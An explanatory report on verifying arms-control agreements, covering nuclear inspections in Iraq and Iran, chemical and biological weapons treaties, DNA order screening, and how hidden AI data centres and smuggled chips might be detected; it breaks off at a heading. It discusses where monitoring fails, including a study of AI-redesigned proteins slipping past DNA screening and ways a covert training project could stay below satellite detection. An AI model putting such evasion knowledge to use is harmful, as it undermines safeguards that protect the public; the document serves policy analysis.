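Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found the declared fuel where it should have been. They had no practical right to look inside the other buildings there, where Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment. Iraq relied mainly on large electromagnets, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and other countries had given up as wasteful. The equipment was bulky and used a lot of power, but few analysts were looking for it.

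When American aircraft began bombing Iraq in January 1991, the target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors later identified more than twenty. The National Academies' account is more favourable to American intelligence, saying that it had considerable evidence of the programme and that the bombing destroyed the key facilities. In both accounts, the programme was larger than outsiders had believed but had not yet made enough material for a bomb.

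The discovery led the IAEA to look at whole countries instead of only the material they declared. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium mines and nuclear research. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs. Under such rules they could have entered the other buildings at Tuwaitha. The protocol is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can refuse it or stop applying it. Lyman notes that even the agency's head of safeguards conceded the protocol would not reveal every hidden site.

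American intelligence agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before the Gulf War, but in October 2002 they wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding it. Much of their case rested on Iraq's attempts to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges but well suited to the artillery rockets that Iraq already made. The American and British governments also said that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

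IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived programme, that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for rockets, and that documents about a uranium deal with Niger were forgeries. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators then searched the country and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

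The inspectors had reached the right conclusion in under four months, but they could not persuade a government that expected Iraq to cheat. Analysts remembered how much they had missed before 1991, and Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years. Someone who already thinks a country is very likely to be hiding a programme may take a failed search as evidence that the programme is well hidden.

### Iran in 2026

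The IAEA's most serious monitoring gap is now in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed several Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. The agency and Iran later reached an agreement on resuming inspections, but Iran ended it that November. The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, says that inspectors had since visited only the nuclear power station at Bushehr and none of Iran's other declared sites, including many that the 2025 bombing did not hit.

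The main concern is 440.9 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to up to 60% before the first attacks. If enriched further, it would be enough for about ten weapons by the agency's measure, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Inspectors had verified almost all of it before June 2025, but they can no longer say how much there is or where it is. Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a plant that completed the enrichment could be much smaller than one that started with natural uranium. The agency has also been unable to inspect Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

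Satellites have filled part of the gap. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial images showed regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium. The images could not show what, if anything, the vehicles were carrying.

Isfahan may also have an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran declared it one day before the June 2025 war, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November confirming that inspectors had still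 not returned to any of the bombed sites. In it, the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting them back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran had told the agency in February that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under threat of attack. It has since also pointed to an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear work (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026).

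Iran has a defensive reason for refusing, since an inspector's report on where the uranium is could help an enemy choose targets. As with Iraq, the refusal alone does not prove guilt. But Iraq had no stockpile of nearly weapons-grade uranium in 2003, so wrongly assuming Iran is innocent could be far more dangerous.

### Whether detection will keep its lead

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), Allison and Herzog try to model how AI might change the balance between hiding a nuclear programme and detecting it. They give a country's ability to evade detection a starting score of 20 and the world's ability to detect it a starting score of 50. Subtracting the detection score from the evasion score gives an index of −30, and a positive index would mean that a secret programme was likely to succeed. In the model, evasion improves along an S-shaped curve as commercial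 AI advances, while detection improves in occasional jumps.

Allison and Herzog chose these scores and growth rates, and describe the index as a way to organise thinking, not a forecast. If the two curves cross, the date reflects their assumptions, not measurements. The different shapes of the curves have better support. Monitoring has often improved after a shock, as it did after Iraq, while commercial AI improves whether or not there is a crisis.

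The model may also overstate how much software alone could help a country evade monitoring. AI could supply some of the tacit knowledge whose absence has held back centrifuge programmes, and perhaps design machines that need even less space and power. It could also help analysts search satellite images and trade records. But a country starting from natural uranium would still need several tons of it for each bomb, and would have to mine it, buy it or take it from a stock that inspectors are counting.

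## Monitoring chemical and biological work

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium, but chemical and biological weapons don't depend on a similarly small set of materials. Much of the equipment for making them is also used to produce plastics, pesticides, vaccines and beer. Both fields have large civilian industries with trade secrets to protect. Inspectors still visit about 200 industrial sites a year under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors.

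### Lists, declarations and factory visits

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It defines a chemical weapon by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts if someone means to kill or harm people with it. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died from a toxin first found in a frog, which chemists once studied as a possible painkiller. Russia denies poisoning him. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty's inspections, responded that using such a toxin to kill would fall under the treaty whether it came from a frog or a laboratory (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

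Inspectors cannot check the purpose of every chemical in every factory, so the treaty also sorts the most worrying ones into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, or closely resemble ones that have, and that have almost no other use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medicine or testing gas masks. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

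The treaty also covers many plants that make no listed chemicals, because some of their equipment could make them. In general, a plant must be declared if it made more than 200 tonnes of organic chemicals in the previous year, or more than 30 tonnes of certain types. Companies report to a national authority, which passes the information to the OPCW. In Britain this authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

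Inspectors then visit a sample of the declared plants, usually with two to five days' notice. The American Chemical Society (ACS) describes these visits as "cooperative events" to check that a declaration is accurate. In 2025 inspectors made 200 industrial inspections in 39 countries: 11 at Schedule 1 sites, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at other chemical plants. The OPCW planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its head warned in March that travel costs and poor security might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

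By mid-2014, countries had declared more than 5,000 industrial sites. If the number is still about the same, 200 visits a year would reach the average site once in 25 years. Inspectors go much more often to sites that handle the most dangerous chemicals, so an ordinary plant would be visited even less often than that. Routine visits are therefore a reasonable check on whether companies fill in their forms honestly, but they would be unlikely to catch a government that hid weapons work in one plant among thousands.

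### Protecting trade secrets

Chemical companies helped design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and governments tested them at working plants before finishing the treaty. American manufacturers then lobbied for the treaty. They did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and they stood to lose exports if the United States did not join, because the treaty restricts trade with non-members.

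The inspectors' equipment limits what they learn. They can set an instrument to compare a sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and display only the matches. They find out whether a forbidden chemical is present without seeing the company's recipe, just as the INF Treaty's X-ray scanner protected missile designs. The OPCW also has strict rules on handling what inspectors do learn. Its deputy head described these rules in *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) as a way to demonstrate compliance while protecting sensitive information.

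However, the instrument will not identify a chemical that is missing from the library. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from a family that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The treaty's members added this family to Schedule 1 only the following year.

### The right that nobody has used

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that suspects another member of breaking the treaty can ask the OPCW's Executive Council to seek an explanation. If its doubts remain after 60 days, it can request a special session of all the members. It can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in the other country, declared or not. The accused government has no right to refuse, and the council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

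The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It may dispute the site's boundary, cover sensitive equipment and lock away unrelated papers, but it must give the team some access within 108 hours of their arrival. Up to five days can pass between the notice and the search. The inspectors watch the exits while they wait. Someone could destroy a file in that time, but removing a production line and every trace of what it had made would be much harder.

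No government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States accused Iran of violating the treaty for years without asking for one. A request might reveal how the accuser got its information, and the accused country might demand an inspection in return. If the inspectors found nothing, a guilty government could also claim that they had cleared it. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but its use looks less likely with each year that passes without a request.

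### What Syria left out

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after rockets carrying nerve agent killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and had shipped them all out of the country by mid-2014. That year the OPCW sent a team to check the declaration, and the team found that it did not match their samples or what Syrian staff told them. The team listed 26 problems, of which only seven had been resolved by March 2026.

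The monitoring detected the violation fairly quickly. But knowing that a declaration was false didn't tell anyone where the missing weapons were, and Bashar al-Assad's government controlled where the inspectors could go. The government also kept using chemical weapons. In January 2026 the OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that a government helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but none asked for a challenge inspection.

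The search made little progress until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let the inspectors back in. Syria's first declaration listed 23 sites, but the inspectors now think more than 100 may have been part of the weapons programme. By March 2026 they had visited 20 of these and interviewed weapons experts from the old government. The new government gave the inspectors 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents.

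Syria's new authorities were willing to host inspectors, but evidence was still lost. Experts from the old chemical weapons programme had told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and inspectors asked the authorities to keep them there. When a team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said they had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, where the inspectors found parts that may have come from them.

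In May 2026 an OPCW team and the Syrian authorities uncovered a store of undeclared weapons (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026). It included rockets of the type that hit Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). The OPCW's members restored Syria's vote in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from the undeclared stock (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). This was the first such work in Syria since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). Some of Syria's weapons had thus stayed hidden from the OPCW for more than twelve years, even though it knew they probably existed.

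### A treaty without inspectors

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, partly because its nuclear weapons seemed to make them unnecessary. Other governments also doubted the military value of biological weapons, so they worried less that a few countries might cheat. The Soviet Union would not have accepted foreign inspectors anyway. The resulting treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, took effect in 1975 and has 189 members, according to The Washington Times (2025). It bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons, but a member that suspects a violation can do little more than consult the other members or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

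The Biological Weapons Convention's support office has four full-time staff, one of them in a temporary post, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 500. Since 1987, members of the biological convention have exchanged annual reports on their laboratories and vaccine plants, but many never send one, and nobody checks those that arrive.

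### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme while the treaty was coming into force. In 1974 it set up Biopreparat, officially to develop drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat did make medical products, which gave it a reason to own fermenters, keep dangerous microbes and recruit biologists, but its secret purpose was to develop biological weapons using modern genetics.

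Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that it had employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites. Estimates for the whole Soviet biological weapons programme, including laboratories under the defence and agriculture ministries, reach about 60,000. That would be about half the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project, but many of the Soviet workers were employed behind a civilian front in peacetime.

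Western intelligence agencies suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, and had been noticing suspicious facilities since the 1970s. Biopreparat's purpose stayed hidden from them for about fifteen years, until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a visit to Paris. The American and British governments raised the matter with Moscow privately, so the public learned little until 1992, when Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed. Alibek moved to the United States that autumn and described it in much more detail.

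In January 1991, before that admission, Soviet officials let American and British experts tour four Biopreparat sites. Alibek, who helped host them, recalls in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the visitors asked about marks on the wall of a chamber that seemed designed for testing explosives. Their hosts said workmen had made the marks with hammers while fitting the door. The visitors left convinced they had seen a weapons programme, but Pasechnik had already told them what to look for.

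A visit can change an expert's mind without changing his government's position. Alibek went on the return visit to American sites that December, saw abandoned buildings and ordinary research, and concluded that the United States no longer had a weapons programme. According to his memoir, his superiors wanted a report stating the opposite.

### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city now called Yekaterinburg. The city had a military microbiology laboratory run by the defence ministry, not Biopreparat. When reports of the outbreak reached the West, American officials suspected an accident at the laboratory. The Soviet government blamed privately bought meat from infected animals, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region's livestock. Soviet doctors presented this explanation at meetings in the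 United States in 1988. Some American scientists found it credible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons.

The KGB had taken the hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. Their findings, published in 1993, showed that the victims had breathed the bacteria in. Meselson and colleagues travelled to the city in 1992 and 1993 to find out where each victim had been. They started from an official list of the dead, visited graves, and asked families where the victims had lived and worked.

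*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) found that most victims had been in a narrow strip of the city on the day of the release. The strip ran about four kilometres south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Farther out, animals had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in this direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill, but not on the other days that could explain the outbreak.

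The study settled the cause because the two explanations implied different locations for the victims. Buyers of bad meat would have lived wherever the sellers went, whereas people exposed to a single plume would all have been downwind of one place. Yeltsin had already conceded in 1992 that the military was responsible. The proof still took fifteen years and depended on an accident, two brave doctors and a change of government. It could not by itself show why the laboratory had been making the bacteria, though the defectors' accounts left little doubt.

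### What an inspector can infer from a fermenter

A fermenter is a tank in which microbes grow. An inspector can estimate from its size how much a plant could make, but not what the plant has made, because the same tank can produce a vaccine, an enzyme for washing powder or a weapon. Swabs may pick up traces of earlier work, and modern genetic tests need very little material. But inspectors cannot infer from harmless microbes what the operators will grow next.

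Vaccine plants are harder to judge, since many have to grow the dangerous organism itself. They also need sealed rooms and filtered air to protect the staff, as a weapons plant would. An inspector can look for things that don't fit the official purpose. A real vaccine plant tests its product, fills vials, and has customers and sales records. If a plant has ten times the capacity its sales require, or the army guards it for no obvious reason, that is suspicious but not conclusive.

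Inspectors learn least from a culture collection, a laboratory's store of living microbes. Hospitals and universities keep dangerous strains for diagnosis and research, so finding one proves little, and failing to find one proves even less because a strain fits in a small tube in a freezer. Nuclear accounting does not work for microbes either. Eight kilograms of plutonium remain eight kilograms until someone adds more, but a few living cells can multiply into any amount, so inspectors gain nothing useful by tracking the size of a stock.

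The most successful biological inspections relied on purchase records. After the Gulf War, Iraq told United Nations inspectors that its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed. The inspectors could not disprove this by examining the fermenters. But suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used, and Iraq could not explain where much of the material had gone. In July 1995, after months of questioning, Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. It admitted to filling weapons with them only after Hussein Kamel defected the following month. These inspectors had powers that no treaty would give them, and Iraq had bought from foreign companies that kept records.

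Around 2000, the Pentagon studied the same problem by having contractors build a small plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment and grow harmless bacteria in it, to learn what signs would reveal such a plant. Journalists who disclosed the project in 2001 reported that the purchases had attracted no attention. One unnoticed plant is weak evidence, but inspectors in Iraq also found that the equipment alone does not look unusual.

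### The protocol that collapsed in 2001

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a verification system after the Cold War. Talks on a legally binding protocol began in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had a nearly complete text. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, accept occasional visits from a new international organisation, and submit to investigations if another member accused them of breaking the convention.

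In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol's text and the approach behind it. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats but would expose secrets from biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Both objections had some merit. The visits were too few and not intrusive enough to have uncovered a program like Biopreparat. A sample from a biotechnology plant can also reveal far more than one from a chemical plant, because a few stolen cells may be enough to grow the company's product. American drug companies opposed routine visits for such reasons, whereas chemical companies had supported routine visits to their own plants. Supporters of the protocol replied that declarations and visits would at least have forced a cheat to maintain a consistent false story for years.

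The nature of biological weapons explains part of the difference between the two treaties. Vaynman and Volpe class biotechnology since 1953 as both widely used and hard to distinguish from weapons. Timing explains much of the rest, because governments wrote the biological treaty when Moscow was refusing inspectors and finished the chemical one after it had begun to accept them. By then, a chemical treaty had also become more urgent. Iraq had killed thousands of people with poison gas in the 1980s, and the superpowers had tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons that they wanted to destroy while observing each other. Biological weapons were supposed to have disappeared already, so inspectors would have had no declared stocks to start from.

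### The talks in 2026

In 2022 the members of the biological convention set up a working group to strengthen it, which put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. The group has to decide by consensus. Most delegations supported the direction of the draft, but Iran and Russia raised objections, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States also questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures.

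By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the text, including almost all the points on verification. But no paragraph binds anyone until everyone accepts the whole document. The Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). Only five negotiating days remained (NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026)), scheduled for 7–11 December, before a conference of all the members in 2027.

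Even if the BWC Working Group succeeds, inspections would not begin soon. Its October 2025 draft proposed another working group to study declarations, visits and investigations and report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. The new group would also have to protect commercial secrets and national security, the two concerns that helped end the last attempt at verification.

The American position may have softened. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (quoted in Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). Fluegel advised other governments to use the political opening and worry less about the details of the proposal. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* was more sceptical,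 after more than two decades of American opposition. AI could help analysts search trade records, publications and satellite images for inconsistencies, but it could not identify what is growing in a tank without data from inside the plant. For fifty years governments have been unable to agree on access to such data.

### How far skill limited these programmes

Biological weapons may be rare more because they are hard to make than because of monitoring. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that problems with expertise and organisation held their programmes back more than a lack of materials or published information did. Microbes are sensitive to small changes in how people handle them, so a method that works in one laboratory may fail in another.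 Much of the skill is tacit knowledge held by teams that have worked together for years and can discuss their failures openly.

Secrecy damages teams that develop chemical and biological weapons. Soviet scientists worked in compartments and often could not learn from colleagues at other sites. One new Soviet plant took years to reproduce a process already in use at another, even though it had the documents and had brought in experienced staff. In Iraq, managers who feared punishment exaggerated their progress. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, failed to make biological weapons before it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995.

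Her cases are good evidence that money and equipment are not enough. But there are few of them, and the Soviet programme did eventually produce weapons despite its secrecy. They also predate tools that might reduce the need for expertise. Critics reply that companies now sell kits, automated machines and outsourced services for tasks that once took a specialist months to learn. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built a relative of the smallpox virus that is harmless to people, using DNA bought from a company. Because they were experienced virologists, the project showed that a small expert team could do the work but did not show whether a beginner could.

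AI could replace some of the expert advice a beginner lacks. *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting and colleagues, asked practical questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists, even though each expert answered questions from their own specialty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gave 153 beginners a series of standard laboratory procedures to carry out. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core set, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. This difference was not meaningful, though the AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks.

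The two results fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that knowing the answer is different from being able to do the work. But both results come from tests of 2025 models, and models from late 2026 are much more capable. At the August talks, the chairman pointed to recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature. A skill barrier can fall without any change that satellite imagery or customs inspections would detect.

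### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories that need a piece of DNA usually order it from a company, which builds it to the sequence they specify. Many suppliers compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. If an order matches, staff check who the customer is and whether there is a legitimate reason for the request, and can refuse the order or inform the authorities. A group of leading suppliers adopted common rules for this screening in 2009, and the American government issued guidance the following year, but both were voluntary.

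Screening avoids part of the disclosure problem because a supplier has to read the sequence anyway to make it. Suppliers also check the customer, because the same fragment might be a routine order from a hospital laboratory but an alarming one from somebody with no known connection to research. However, companies that screen carefully spend staff time on false alarms, since harmless organisms share many sequences with dangerous ones, and a rival that skips the checks can deliver faster and charge less.

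Screening also misses a lot. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for fragments of a dangerous virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The team worked with the software's makers on an update, which caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. Suppliers' defences can therefore improve quickly once someone reports a gap to them.

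Some laboratories now own machines that make short pieces of DNA, so nobody outside the laboratory sees the sequence unless the machine checks it. A government could equip its own institutes in the same way, so screening at suppliers would be of little use against a state programme like Biopreparat. Screening might stop individuals or small groups that have to buy what they need, and treaty inspectors would have little chance of finding such people.

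## Detecting hidden AI data centres and research

A biological weapons project can fit inside an ordinary laboratory, but developers train the most advanced AI models on many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories make. The chips need a building, staff, a large supply of electricity and cooling equipment, and outsiders can look for each of these. No treaty limits AI yet, so there is no inspection record to judge. The evidence on detection comes from public attempts to map the industry, the enforcement of American export controls, and studies of what an agreement would need.

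### A footprint that shrinks

A project using 100,000 H100 chips would need about 130 megawatts (MW) to run them. If performance per watt keeps improving 1.6-fold a year, chips made three years later could provide the same computing capacity with about 32 MW.

Better training methods further reduce the power needed. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds a year. If both trends continued, the power needed would fall nearly fivefold a year, from 130 MW to about 27 MW after one year and under 6 MW after two.

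This calculation is rough. Either trend may change, and a hidden project would have to learn the better methods or reinvent them. Developers of the most powerful models also keep using more computing, so a project trying to match them would stay large. But under an agreement that banned models above a fixed level of ability, monitors would have to look for smaller sites every year.

The size of the smallest data centre that must be detectable depends on where an agreement sets its training limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international rules on AI. Four would ban training runs above a set number of arithmetic operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 of them could reach the lowest limit in about a month, while 100,000 would need more than nine months to reach the highest.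 Enforcing the lowest limit therefore means finding sites with about 1,000 H100s, which draw about 1 MW.

### What satellites and power records reveal

Cooling equipment is the best external sign of an AI data centre. The table, based on Koopmanschap and Barten, shows how this sign becomes less noticeable at smaller sites.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | Where else it appears |
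|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | About 43% of American commercial buildings |

Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

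In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested a program designed to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite detection is reliable above about 10 MW, but acknowledge that the figure rests on this one analysis. Four missed sites are too few to establish the true limit, and intelligence agencies may do better. A high detection rate is also of limited use if the program flags many buildings that are not data centres.

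The 10 MW limit applies to power rather than computing capacity. A 10 MW site could hold about 10,000 H100s, but with chips three years newer it would have the computing capacity of about 41,000 H100s. If cooling equipment stays in proportion to power, the computing capacity of the largest project that satellites might miss will grow every year.

Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures from more angles, but they can still photograph only the outside of a building, and a government can keep them out of its airspace. Electricity records help because a data centre's demand stays nearly flat, while most buildings use much less power at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have flat demand too. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with more than 10,000 MW of combined capacity, some as large as 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate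 of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An analyst would need the electricity company's cooperation to see its records, and a state that generated its own power could avoid them.

Those limits assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of the range would be difficult to hide. They do not estimate how likely such sites are, and say that researchers have barely studied concealment.

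Documents can reveal a site before anyone builds it. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg found project papers showing that developers expected to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 planned data centres in the Chinese regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. The papers did not explain how the developers would obtain the chips, and they do not show that the developers succeeded. A covert state project would presumably avoid filing such paperwork, so governments would depend more on their own spies and sensors to find one. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without another country's help.

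### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that monitors should track chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret buildings. Their main reason is that developers may be able to split a large training run among many sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would have 100,000 in total, but each site would draw only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the work made it 30% more expensive, a government determined to cheat could afford it.

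Google has trained a Gemini model across several large data centres, but training over many small, distant sites is much less advanced. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised training run at about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models. It also cites an estimate that training a leading model on ordinary phones and computers would take 5–10% of the world's supply, which no government could enlist secretly. Twenty sites full of AI chips are a more realistic worry, since a state could connect them with fast private cables.

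Tracking chips is practical because the supply chain depends on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all of the chips, and only three companies make the special memory the chips need. Inspectors can also count individual chips, as they can fuel rods but not plutonium dissolved in acid. Searching data centres is less efficient because AI used less than a fifth of their electricity in 2024. It also worsens the disclosure problem because some data centres that aren't used for AI run classified government networks.

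Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these (78%) to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify most of these owners, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

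Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to particular data centres, though it had searched only for large ones. The ceiling of a million also assumes that the known owners still have the chips they bought, and some may not. Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation that investigates illicit trade, found that the company's complicated ownership may lead back to China.

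### Chips that have already gone missing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

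Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had left legitimate channels, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted this figure for false allegations, chips that may never have reached China, and undetected smuggling, which gave a central estimate of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each was likely to handle and added an allowance for buyers who bypassed those sellers, which gave about 700,000.

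The two estimates are close, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the smuggling, a figure it based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its model of the grey market follows an earlier one by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so its broad agreement with that study is weaker support than agreement between independent methods would be.

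Two alleged schemes make up nearly nine-tenths of the known cases. One is the gap at Megaspeed. In the other, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion through a front company. By comparison, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. Investigators can learn much more by catching one large smuggler than by finding a few dozen shipments, because the arrest also exposes earlier deals.

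A single inspection by the manufacturer does not stop chips from being moved later. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI nevertheless counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled. Continuous tracking would need something like the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use.

Chips smuggled into China went to many buyers, and selling them is legal there, so they are not the same as a secret national project. If the Chinese government joined an agreement and meant to honour it, it could probably find most of them. They would also be convenient to leave out of its declaration if it meant to cheat, because no foreign company has a record of where they are.

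### How much a covert project could hold

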